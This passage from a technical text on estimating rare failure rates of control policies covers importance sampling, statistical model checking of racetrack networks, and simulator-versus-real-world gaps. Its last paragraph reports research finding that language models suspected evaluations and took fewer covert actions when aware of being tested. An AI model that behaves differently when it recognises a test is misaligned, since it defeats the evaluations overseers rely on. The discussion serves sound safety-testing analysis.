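Suppose that 99% of starting states are ordinary, and the policy fails in one of every 10,000 runs from them. The other 1% are difficult, and the policy fails in one of every ten runs from those. The true failure rate is $0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1$, or about 0.11%. In 1,000 random runs, the tester would expect about one failure, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

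Now the tester takes half of the 1,000 starting states from the difficult group. These 500 runs produce about 50 failures. Difficult states are 50 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.02, and the estimate is $50 \times 0.02 / 1000$, or 0.1%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%.

The estimate usually falls slightly short of 0.11% because the 500 runs from ordinary states usually contain no failure. About one time in 20 they do, and because a failure from an ordinary state has a weight of 1.98, a single one raises the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The estimate is unbiased, which means it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the result of any one experiment can still be well off.

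The estimate is unbiased only if the tester gives every state from which the policy can fail some chance of being picked. If the tester picks only difficult states, the result will leave out failures that start from ordinary states, however many runs there are.

### Choosing how often to test each state

Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from state $x$. In the example, about 24% of the tests would then come from the difficult group. Random testing would need roughly 6.5 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

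Uesato and colleagues show that the fastest way to find a failure is to run the policy repeatedly from the state where it is most likely to fail. This search does not measure the overall failure rate, because it ignores every other state.

In practice nobody knows $f$, so Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it. The finished humanoid policy falls too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the policy, from partway through training, which fell much more often. If an earlier version fell 100 times as often from the same kinds of pose, it provides 100 times as many examples. The predictions may be much too high for the finished policy, but this does no harm if they are too high by the same factor everywhere, because only their relative sizes affect which states the method tests.

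With the predictions in hand, the method works as follows.

1. Draw a starting state at random from the distribution of interest.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is its predicted failure probability. Otherwise draw again.
3. Run the policy from the state. If the run fails, add $1/\sqrt{f}$ to a running total.
4. When the planned number of runs is complete, divide the total by that number. Multiply the result by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large number of random starting states.

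For example, a state with a predicted failure probability of 0.04 has a one-in-five chance of being kept, and a failure from it adds 5 to the total. Only step 3 uses the simulator, so the method can discard thousands of harmless states with little computation.

To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within 10% with 95% confidence, a tester using random testing would have to see about 384 falls, which would take 42 million runs. Uesato and colleagues report that a reliable estimate would otherwise take more simulation than the whole training, and that their method reduced this to a practical amount.

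The method relies on the finished policy failing in ways related to those of its earlier versions. Suppose the finished policy has a new fault and always falls from a certain pose, but the network predicts a failure probability of 0.0001 for that pose. The method keeps the pose only one time in 100, and a fall from it adds 100 to the total. Most experiments would miss the fault and give an estimate that is too low, while a few would find it and give one that is far too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but the result of a single experiment could be badly wrong. Setting a minimum for the predictions reduces this risk. With a minimum of 0.01, the method would keep the pose one time in ten.

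Importance sampling can't easily turn an ordinary fuzzer's results into an estimate of how often a policy fails. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing corrections modelled on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from ecology, which gives each observation more weight the less likely it was to enter the sample. For MDPFuzz, a tester would have to calculate how likely each test was, given the pool at that moment. Even then, the estimate would miss failures in states far from the pool, because MDPFuzz's small mutations have practically no chance of reaching those states. It is simpler to divide the budget, using the fuzzer to find failures for the developer to fix and a separate set of random or properly weighted runs to estimate the final policy's failure rate.

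### Statistical model checking

Deep statistical model checking samples random runs of a formal model in which the policy chooses the actions. It reports, with a margin of error, the proportion of runs that have a certain property, such as ending in a crash.

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to neural networks that drive a vehicle around a racetrack drawn on a grid. At each step the network picks one of nine changes in speed, which has a 20% chance of not taking effect because the road is slippery. For every cell on the map, the program estimated how likely the vehicle was to crash if it started there from a standstill. Each estimate had a 95% chance of being within 0.01 of the true value.

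The number of runs this takes depends on the policy. The usual approximation gives about 9,600 runs if the vehicle crashes half the time and about 380 if it crashes 1% of the time. Gros and colleagues saw this pattern during training. Networks with little training crashed almost every time and well-trained ones almost always reached the goal, so both were quick to analyse, while those in between took the longest.

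On the smallest of the three maps, the risk of a crash was mostly below 10%. On the other two it was above 50% over large areas, even though the networks tested were those with the highest reward in training. On one of these maps, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, while the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. A developer who watched only the average reward would have kept the later network, which was worse in that area.

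When Gros and colleagues divided a map into finer cells, the number of runs per cell barely increased, even though the model grew to almost 150 million states. Covering all the cells still took a lot of computation, and the scaling experiments used 158,377 hours of processing time. The tests covered only a small part of the model. The finest map had 150 by 165 cells, so there were at most 24,750 starting points, or about one for every 6,000 states. In most of the remaining states, the vehicle is already moving.

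An error of 0.01 is also too large for rare failures, because the test can't distinguish a policy that crashes once in 200 runs from one that crashes once in 20,000. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs "may explode" when the event is rare, a problem that importance sampling addresses.

The statistics don't depend on a formal model, so a tester could draw the same kind of map using a simulator that can start a run in any state. Gros and colleagues had a model, which also let them compare a network with the best possible policy on a road where changes in speed failed 50% of the time instead of 20%. The network did as well as the best policy near the goal but much worse elsewhere, so the slippery road alone couldn't explain its failures.

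### From the simulator to the real world

The slippery-road test also illustrates the gap between a simulator and the world. The network stayed the same, and only one number in its environment changed. A measured failure rate of 20% would have been a poor estimate for a road where the true rate was 50%, no matter how many runs it was based on.

Some differences are easy to allow for. Suppose the simulator reproduces each situation accurately but gets their frequencies wrong. If no situation is more than three times as common on real roads as in the tests, the real failure rate is at most three times the simulated one, and the bound after 5,000 runs without a failure rises from 0.06% to 0.18%. A tester who knows the real frequencies can correct the estimate directly by weighting the runs with importance sampling.

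Weighting the runs differently can't account for situations the simulator leaves out. If it has no black ice, no run tests the policy on black ice. Suppose the missing situations cause one crash in 10,000 real drives. Three million simulator runs without a crash would support an upper bound of one crash in a million drives, but the true rate would be 100 times higher. Beyond a certain point, more runs only make the estimate of the simulator's own crash rate more precise.

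To find out how far a simulator can be trusted, a developer has to run the same policy in the simulator and in the real world and compare the results. The rule of three limits this comparison too. If 300 real drives pass without a crash, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1%, about 17 times the bound from 5,000 clean simulator runs. The comparison can therefore confirm that the simulator gets common failures right, but the rare failures, for which developers most need a simulator, are the hardest to check.

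A failure found in the simulator is easier to check than a result with no failures, because a developer can recreate the failure on a test track and see whether the real car behaves the same way. If it does, the fault is real, however inaccurate the simulator is in other respects. Otherwise, the developer has found an error in the simulator.

A formal model has the same gap, so Pranger and colleagues claim their guarantee only "under the given model". Marzari and colleagues ask whether guarantees should instead apply to a set of possible environments. For the racetrack, that might mean proving that a network is safe for every slip probability between 10% and 50%. The proof would be harder, but the guarantee would hold even if the estimated slip probability were wrong, provided the true one was within that range. It would still not cover a hazard that nobody thought to include.

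More capable systems may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Language models that control software can reason about whether they are in a simulator, while a small driving network can't, although it may react to details that only simulated images contain. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI report that models often showed in their written reasoning that they suspected an evaluation, and that this awareness made them less likely to take covert actions. If a system behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the bound of $3/n$ applies only to its behaviour under test. More runs in the same simulator would tighten that bound without bringing it closer to the failure rate in use.
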